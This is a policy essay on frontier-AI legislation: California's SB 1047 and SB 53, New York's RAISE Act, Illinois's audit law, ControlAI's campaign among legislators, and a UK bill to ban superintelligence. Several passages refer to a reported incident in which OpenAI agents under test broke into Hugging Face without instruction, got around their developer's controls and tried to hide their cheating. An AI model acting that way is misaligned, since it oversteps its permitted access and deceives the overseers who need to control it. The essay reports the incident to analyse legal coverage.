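Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which passed in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and misuse, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning it could stop the training and switch off every copy it controlled.

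The bill also banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban covered internal use of the model for anything except training or reasonably evaluating it, so a company could not have used a dangerous model to build its successor.

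This was a binding limit, although no official would have had to approve a model in advance. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could then have sued for an injunction, damages or a fine. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, but courts already decide whether manufacturers have taken reasonable care, and the bill would have required them to consider how a developer's precautions compared with those of its rivals.

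SB 1047 would have applied not only to developers but also to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, the peak rate of the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. Operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. An operator could then have stopped a training run if the developer refused to.

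Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a state might have to act alone. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly that the bill chose models by cost and computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He did not mention the shutdown requirement or the ban on risky releases.

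Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which had passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore still selects companies by size, the feature Newsom had criticised. It is also harder to update. Under SB 1047 a state agency would have updated the threshold every year by regulation, whereas under SB 53 the Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations.

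Newsom could reply that a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the rule only requires a company to publish documents. That is a fair defence of SB 53, but it means his real disagreement was with the restrictions. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* also gives a political reason. The first bill had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about upsetting the technology industry.

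After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report called for transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 contains both. The report also recommended independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but SB 53 does not include them. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Newsom said the bill "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California (2025)).

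SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. As introduced in March 2025, the bill required an annual independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly attributes the removals to the governor's later rewrite.

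Under the version that the New York State Legislature passed, a large developer still could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a restriction almost identical to the one in SB 1047. Two Republican senators, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were among the bill's co-sponsors.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies had been urging her to follow California and that her draft dropped the ban on risky releases. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December "on the basis of this agreement", according to her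 approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul presented the law as a common standard with California while the federal government failed to act. Matching California meant giving up the restrictions Newsom had already vetoed, although two states could also share a strict standard.

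Legislators won some things back in the amended act, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge developers for its costs. In the New York State Senate announcement *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes highlighted the office as a protection that California lacked.

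The amended act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office cannot refuse a company because its model is dangerous, so the requirement falls short of a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
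|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
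| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None | None |
| Duties on computing operators | Identify large customers and be able to cut them off | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

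### Narrower definitions

The definition of an incident changed, although the table makes incident reporting look like the provision that survived best, especially in New York, where the 72-hour deadline stayed the same. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The enacted laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also cover theft of a model's weights that injures someone, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

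The attack on Hugging Face probably met the older definition, since nobody had asked the agents to break in. It is much less clear that OpenAI had to report it under SB 53, which was in force at the time. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause might apply because the agents tried to hide their cheating. That clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If it could, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public.

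The laws also cover fewer companies in full. New York's first version defined a large developer by how much it had spent on training, and the final version uses revenue, as California does. A start-up that had spent $1 billion on training and earned $100 million would have been a large developer under the first version but not under the final one. Such a company could be building one of the most capable models in the world. It must still publish basic facts about its models and report incidents, but in both states only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

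The amendments to the RAISE Act also removed its coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, when they adopted California's definition. A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability and take far less computation to train. The first version of the act covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train. This provision addressed the danger Newsom gave as his reason for vetoing SB 1047, that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one.

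### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Hugging Face disclosed its breach ten days later, so the breach cannot explain why the audit requirement survived. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Pritzker presented the law as making Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth" (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

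Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that some duties under the Illinois law begin in January 2027, but the safety framework and the audit do not start until 1 January 2028. Audits would have begun two years earlier under SB 1047. A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days to hire an auditor, and New York's abandoned clause included the same grace period. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the same 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines as New York's, and reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

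Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. They will check whether a developer has met its obligations under the Illinois act and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is different from checking whether a model is safe. If a company's framework allows it to release a model once its filters block 90% of requests for help with weapons, an auditor can confirm that the company measured the rate properly and reached 90%. The company still decides whether 90% is good enough, unless the state challenges the framework.

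An audit that covers only compliance still has some value. Before the Hugging Face attack, an outside auditor might have asked OpenAI who had the authority to stop an evaluation. But the audit happens once a year and can only identify past failures or weak procedures. It doesn't delay releases, which may be why an audit requirement was easier to enact than a ban.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began as a plan for the state to recognise independent organisations that could certify AI developers, similar to the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, neither bill would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor or allowed an official to reject a model.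 Illinois could create some demand for such auditors, because most of the companies its law covers are based in California.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three. This is plausible, because few companies would build a separate version for Illinois. By the same reasoning, Newsom's decision on SB 1047's ban affected releases across the country. The standard could be short-lived, however, because the FRONTIER Act would override much of it.

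### What the sponsors concluded

Both legislatures voted for a binding limit, which Congress has never done. Those votes may overstate legislators' support, since a member can vote for a strict bill expecting the governor to veto it or negotiate a weaker version. But the immediate obstacle in each state was the governor. California's legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

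After the veto, Wiener said that companies building powerful AI "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. A year later he thanked Newsom for working with him to refine SB 53, though the new law did not include the restrictions he had wanted in 2024. Its findings reflect this, describing the law's purpose as more transparency and adding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". New York's amended act contains the same passage.

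Supporters of the state laws treated them as a base to build on. MultiState expected safety advocates to press for audits again after New York and California left them out, and Illinois required them within months. No state has yet restored the ban on releasing dangerous models or the shutdown requirement. The sponsors' approach has added more checking, but companies still decide what to release.

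In November voters elected Wiener to succeed Pelosi in her San Francisco seat in the US House. His federal programme includes safety requirements, independently verified standards, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring. He also wants to revive the US Digital Service to advise agencies on AI. Independently verified standards could improve on SB 53, under which each company writes the framework it must follow. The size of the improvement would depend on who set the standards and whether a company that failed to meet them could still release its model after paying the fine.

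## ControlAI's campaign among legislators in Britain, Canada and Germany

ControlAI, a non-profit with at most 15 staff in early 2026, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence because it believes the technology could cause human extinction. It has recruited legislators in Britain, Canada and Germany one at a time, starting before there was a bill for them to support. In California and New York, by contrast, legislators wrote their own frontier AI bills and then looked for votes. More than 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by July 2026.

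### From a cold approach to a signature

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a process with five steps. ControlAI's staff began in December 2024 by contacting MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) with whom they had no connection. If a legislator agreed to meet, a staff member explained the risk of extinction in private. The staff member then asked the legislator to sign a short statement, and ControlAI published the names of those who agreed. Finally, it encouraged signatories to speak out publicly and to act in Parliament by securing a debate or proposing an amendment. About three people did this work in Britain.

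Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, says that many legislators had never heard of the risks of superintelligence before meeting with ControlAI. Publishing the names of those who sign makes it harder for them to drop the position quietly, and shows hesitant colleagues that members of their own party have already taken it.

About 48.5% of the legislators who met with ControlAI and did not already support its campaign signed after the meeting. The rate would probably be lower across Parliament, because legislators who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. By May 2026 ControlAI had held at least 160 meetings, which at that rate would account for about 78 of its 125 signatures. Dozens of legislators therefore probably signed by email or because they already agreed.

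ControlAI also gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings have been far more productive, although a legislator who has received such emails may be more willing to accept a meeting.

Fewer signatories go on to the last two steps. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from the briefings. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the British bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. Like the Lords amendments that the government has rejected, it would have let a minister order an emergency shutdown. It would also have required a report on possible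 causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Even if all 11 had signed ControlAI's statement, they would have made up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it.

### What British signatories asked for

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The Labour Party made that promise before it won the 2024 election.

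Signatories therefore did not ask for a ban, a pause or a licence. A government could keep the promise by making companies submit their models for testing, or just by requiring them to publish safety plans, as California does. The second paragraph says that superintelligence *would* compromise global security, so it is odd to conclude that it only needs regulating, since nobody should build such a technology. But the mild request made the statement easier to sign, particularly for Labour MPs, who could present it as support for their own party's policy.

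Supporters sometimes overstate what the signatories agreed to. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign whose proposals included banning superintelligence and licensing advanced AI. ControlAI does propose both, but the signatories agreed only to the three paragraphs they signed.

The number of British supporters grew quickly at first. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th on 11 November 2025, less than a week after it announced 85. The total passed 100 in December, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*, and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in late July. Growth may have slowed by then, but the Hugging Face attack had only just become public, and any signatures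 it prompted would have come later. ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

Of the 125 supporters in May, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot make law on national security. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

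Several signatories have held relevant ministerial posts. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, was defence secretary. Viscount Camrose was minister for AI in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which chose not to legislate on frontier models. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, was culture secretary, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds was minister for international development. Their support suggests that experience of government does not make people dismiss the risk. Former ministers can also give such support more easily than serving ones, who must publicly support government policy.

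### The Lords debates of January 2026

Two signatories secured debates in the House of Lords. In each, a member asked the government a question, others made short speeches and a minister replied. This type of debate does not include a vote, so neither showed how many peers agreed.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He had taken his question from a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years to act.

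Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that 12 peers spoke before the minister. Nine are on ControlAI's list of supporters, so the debate is weak evidence of opinion across the Lords. The supporters also differed in their views. Baroness Kidron was at least as worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies as about runaway AI. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence before any regulation, and did not ask for a ban.

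Baroness Harding, who is not on the list, suggested an example of making rules early. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time, they could do so for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years and is a helpful precedent for legislating before a technology exists, although inspectors can count days much more easily than they can measure an AI model's intelligence.

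Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use and that one bill could hardly cover everything. He also cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 frontier models, and a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating use let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong replied that the government had to be careful about which level to regulate and was still consulting people in the field.

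Clement-Jones's question seemed more relevant six months later, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and no regulator overseeing a particular use of AI would have been responsible for it.

In the second debate, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who has served as a minister under three Labour prime ministers, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI for its support. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argues that Britain can regulate the most powerful models without sacrificing growth, because beneficial uses would remain free to flourish.

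Hunt told the Lords that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. He cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as agreements countries had reached in difficult times. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said a week earlier that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Clement-Jones added the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, though it was not universally ratified until 2009. Industry had substitutes for the chemicals the protocol restricted, but nothing would replace the profits and power that companies and governments expect from superintelligence.

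Opinion was much more divided among the ten peers who spoke before the minister, only four of whom were on ControlAI's list (Hansard, 2026). Five speakers supported a moratorium or an international prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former Conservative security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He suggested that the government consult on giving the institute legal power to compel testing. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would not work, and Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress the technology.

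Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, and said he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted itself. The comparison is doubtful at present, because a terrorist group could not hide the cluster of chips that a frontier training run needs. A hostile state could more plausibly assemble a cluster or steal a finished model. Markham was also objecting to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Still, an international agreement would raise the same problem if North Korea refused to join.

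Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, repeated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use and said she could not speculate about legislation. She added that Britain would be safest if it were competitive in AI, because it matters who builds and influences the models. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. Lloyd's argument assumes that a country with strong AI companies can steer the technology. Hunt would reply that the companies feel compelled to race, so joining the race gives Britain no way to slow it.

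### Canada and Germany

ControlAI asks for more in Canada, where its *Campaign Statement* calls on the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The phrase, which Reagan used in his nuclear talks with Gorbachev, implies that countries would check one another's compliance. Signatories do not ask for a Canadian law, so the government could meet the request by opening negotiations, even if they failed.

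The definition in the Canadian statement also differs from the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, which compares AI with human performance. The Canadian definition covers systems that can, without human direction, compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability. OpenAI's agents escaped oversight in July but did not upend international stability, so they probably would not have qualified. Like Casar's informal definition, the Canadian one is hard to apply to a model before something has gone wrong.

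More than 30 MPs and senators supported the Canadian campaign at its launch, a few days before the federal government published its national AI strategy. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* lists senators, an independent MP, Conservatives and Liberals, including the former cabinet ministers Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. The statement's page has 13 entries, so the total of more than 30 appears to include the whole Bloc caucus. A party's collective support may be worth more than individual signatures because its MPs can vote together, but it does not show that each of them attended a briefing and was persuaded.

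The Canadian campaign is led by a ControlAI staff member, Samuel Buteau, who used to work on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. ControlAI says that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026. Even counting the Bloc's MPs, its supporters at the launch came to about a quarter of that number, half the British rate. The lower rate is not surprising, since the Canadian campaign was newer and made a stronger demand.

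Miotti credits ControlAI with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. ControlAI's representatives have testified to two committees of the Canadian House of Commons and two of the Senate. According to the House of Commons transcript, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, urged the ethics committee to prevent superintelligence on Canadian soil and to seek an international agreement restricting recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, testified at the same meeting. Other witnesses in the series included Max Tegmark and a representative of MIRI, both of whom favour strict limits.

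These hearings put the case for prohibition on the public record, which the private briefings could not do. They are weaker evidence that Canadian legislators had reached the same conclusion independently, because the group that says it prompted the hearings also supplied several of the witnesses. Not every witness shared the group's priorities. When Leahy appeared before a Senate committee in April 2026, the other panel member, law professor Emily Laidlaw, focused on updating Canada's existing laws, according to the Senate of Canada.

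The German campaign has achieved much less. ControlAI had one staff member there in early 2026 and, by Miotti's account, the number of legislators briefed in Canada and Germany together rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag. It looks like an unfinished draft, since it still calls on Canada to negotiate the treaty and invites members of the House of Lords to sign.

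German law requires lobbyists to register their aims. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag lobby register, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), gives its goal as reducing the risks of powerful AI through safety standards and oversight. It does not mention a prohibition, although ControlAI's founder has called for one in every country where the group works.

### Whether pledges change policy

lgonza and a co-author tried to judge the British campaign by comparing it with eight others that had sought political support in the UK. They collected figures on how many supporters each campaign recruited, how long it took and how many staff it used, and noted advantages such as famous backers or founders with political connections. They found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each member of staff working on Parliament. Only two of the other campaigns recruited parliamentarians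 as quickly, and both had more resources.

The evaluation is not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They also conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, so it matters what they chose to count.

The evaluation's most important choice was to count peers and members of the devolved legislatures alongside MPs, even though some of the other campaigns had recruited only MPs. ControlAI compares less favourably when only MPs are counted. The table uses the evaluation's figures for ControlAI and three older campaigns.

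| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (2005), for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| People's Pledge (2011), for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 | Contributed to the 2016 referendum |
| Zero Hour (2020), for the Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1 to 2 | No law by May 2026 |
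| ControlAI (2024), for binding regulation of AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 | Two Lords debates and a proposed amendment |

On this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, which had fewer staff, and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. But the other campaigns worked on familiar subjects, while few MPs had thought about superintelligence in 2024. Support from peers also matters, since they can amend bills and secure debates. ControlAI's record is good for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but the claim that it is among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics depends on who counts as a parliamentarian.

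ControlAI's effect is harder to judge. lgonza admits that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing, because AI was constantly in the news. Fairfax told the Lords that he had first raised his concerns there in his twenties, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. ControlAI probably gave people like them a useful occasion to act together, but it did not convert them. The evaluation's main argument for ControlAI's influence is that legislators had spoken out in such numbers only in Britain. The Canadian signatures strengthen that argument a little, because they also followed a programme of briefings.

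The older campaigns also show that a large number of signatures is not enough. The Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, an easy step. But 64% of them signed, about 200,000 people wrote letters, and the government announced a climate bill within 18 months. The People's Pledge had far fewer MPs, but it had a sympathetic press and a public that already favoured a referendum, and 81 Conservative MPs defied their party in a vote on holding one in October 2011. Zero Hour has won the support of more than twice as many MPs as the People's Pledge but has not secured a law. In the two successful cases, ministers had reason to fear losing a vote or an election. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs could not defeat a government with a large majority, and a signature does not show that an MP would vote against the party on AI.

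Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. The group concentrated on legislators without government jobs, who are easier to meet but cannot decide policy.

British policy changed in 2026, though not clearly because of the pledge. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies,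 and public benefit.

Burnham drew on a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also cited a cyberattack that had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before, and said the attackers had used AI tools. ControlAI had been briefing legislators on loss of control for almost two years by then, which may have made some of them more receptive to Burnham's warning. But the letter and the attack explain his change of tone more directly.

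Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, guardrails, and serious investment in British AI. Burnham has come close to recognising the threat formally and has promised to seek guardrails abroad. He has not adopted Fairfax's request to prevent superintelligence in Britain. In September his government turned down a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking him to support a ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

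## The United Kingdom's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill containing the ban that those MPs and peers wanted Burnham to support in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. An MP can introduce such a bill with only a title and a short summary, so the details here come from ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It would also restrict the resources, abilities and research that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

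### A definition based on effects

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. These authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and police forces. The US bill's test is whether a system outperforms people in most fields, but Sobel's bill does not mention human performance.

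This avoids arguments about which fields to test and which humans to compare a model with. It also comes closer to what the bill's supporters fear. An AI better at mathematics than any human would be legal if it posed no threat to the authorities, while a much narrower system that was extremely good at hacking might not be.

The bill's definition does not require a system to act on its own. The definition in Sobel's March amendment to the cyber security bill did, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and otherwise closely resembled the one in ControlAI's Canadian statement. Without that requirement, the law could cover a weapon directed by a hostile state, but it could also cover tools whose danger depends mostly on the person using them.

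The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would probably not qualify under the bill. They got around OpenAI's controls and took over a company's servers, but neither company is a relevant authority. A prosecutor would have to show that the same agents could have disabled a British ministry or police force, and that this would have seriously damaged national security. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June, but it retrieved files and did not stop the government from functioning.

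The November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is harder to classify. It forced a government department's services offline, so it arguably made a relevant authority ineffective. The maker of the tools could answer that a temporary loss of benefit services does not seriously damage national security, and that the hackers did the damage. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the tools, so it is impossible to say which side would win. But if a similar attack had disabled the police during a terrorist incident, the definition might cover a hacking tool that already exists.

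Suppose a London company builds a model to defend computer networks. When testers tell it to attack a replica of the police's systems, it locks the staff out for three days in 8 of 20 attempts. The model has never disobeyed an instruction, and the company keeps it on computers with no outside connection. A prosecutor would argue that the model *can* cause serious damage, because it needs only a connection and an instruction. The company would argue that it cannot while it stays on those computers. The draft does not specify whether to judge a system with or without its safeguards, or how often an attack must succeed. The Hugging Face attack supports the prosecutor's argument, because OpenAI had also believed its agents were cut off.

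Offences under the ban would be tried in the Crown Court, so a jury would decide whether a model met the definition of superintelligence, probably after hearing experts disagree. No official could settle the question by declaring the model superintelligent. A jury can decide only after someone has built the system or tried to, so the bill gives the home secretary powers that apply earlier, when a developer is working on what the bill calls precursors.

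### Controls on precursors

The draft treats computing power as a precursor resource. The home secretary would designate its main suppliers, who would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Suppliers would also have to report any customer they suspected of using their computers to break the law. The bill would not cap the amount of computation.

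The bill would count four abilities as precursor skills, but only if a system can use them without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The home secretary would have to write rules to stop developers from materially improving these skills, such as a requirement to filter training data. The rules would have to be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary would have to review the reasoning behind them every six months.

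Those rules could affect much more than superintelligence. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at finding security flaws, and the draft requires the home secretary to address such "transferable gains". Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the cause is "not about AI in general", which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. Whether that would be true of the bill depends on regulations that nobody has written. Strict regulations could stop British companies from improving general-purpose models, while lenient ones would change little.

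Automated AI research is the only precursor that the bill would ban outright. The ban covers work meant to let AI systems carry out much of AI research, if those systems choose or materially influence its goals, designs or methods and no person approves these before each important stage. It is the British counterpart of Khanna's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, but is easier to apply because an inspector can check who approved what. The draft does not count "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when judging precursor skills, but it has no such rule for research, so a company could stay legal by having an employee approve 200 proposals a day without reading them.

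### Offences and emergency powers

The life sentence would apply to individuals who intentionally develop superintelligence and to those who recklessly ignore the risk of doing so. If their work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume the risk was substantial. Developers could not defend an intentional offence by arguing that the work was meant to be beneficial or that they had followed a voluntary safety code. Employees who took part could be convicted unless they proved that they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable precautions. The prohibitions would also bind the government, so the intelligence services could not build a superintelligence.

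The maximum fine for a company would be £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model weights, code and hardware involved and order their destruction, unless investigators needed them. For a company that had spent billions on a model, losing it might be as severe a penalty as the fine.

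The home secretary could also issue an emergency direction to stop work or restrict a system, even if the company had broken no rule. The home secretary would need to reasonably believe that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. A direction could last six months, longer than the FRONTIER Act's provisional 45 days, and the home secretary could renew it after giving Parliament reasons. The draft has no appeal procedure, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review.

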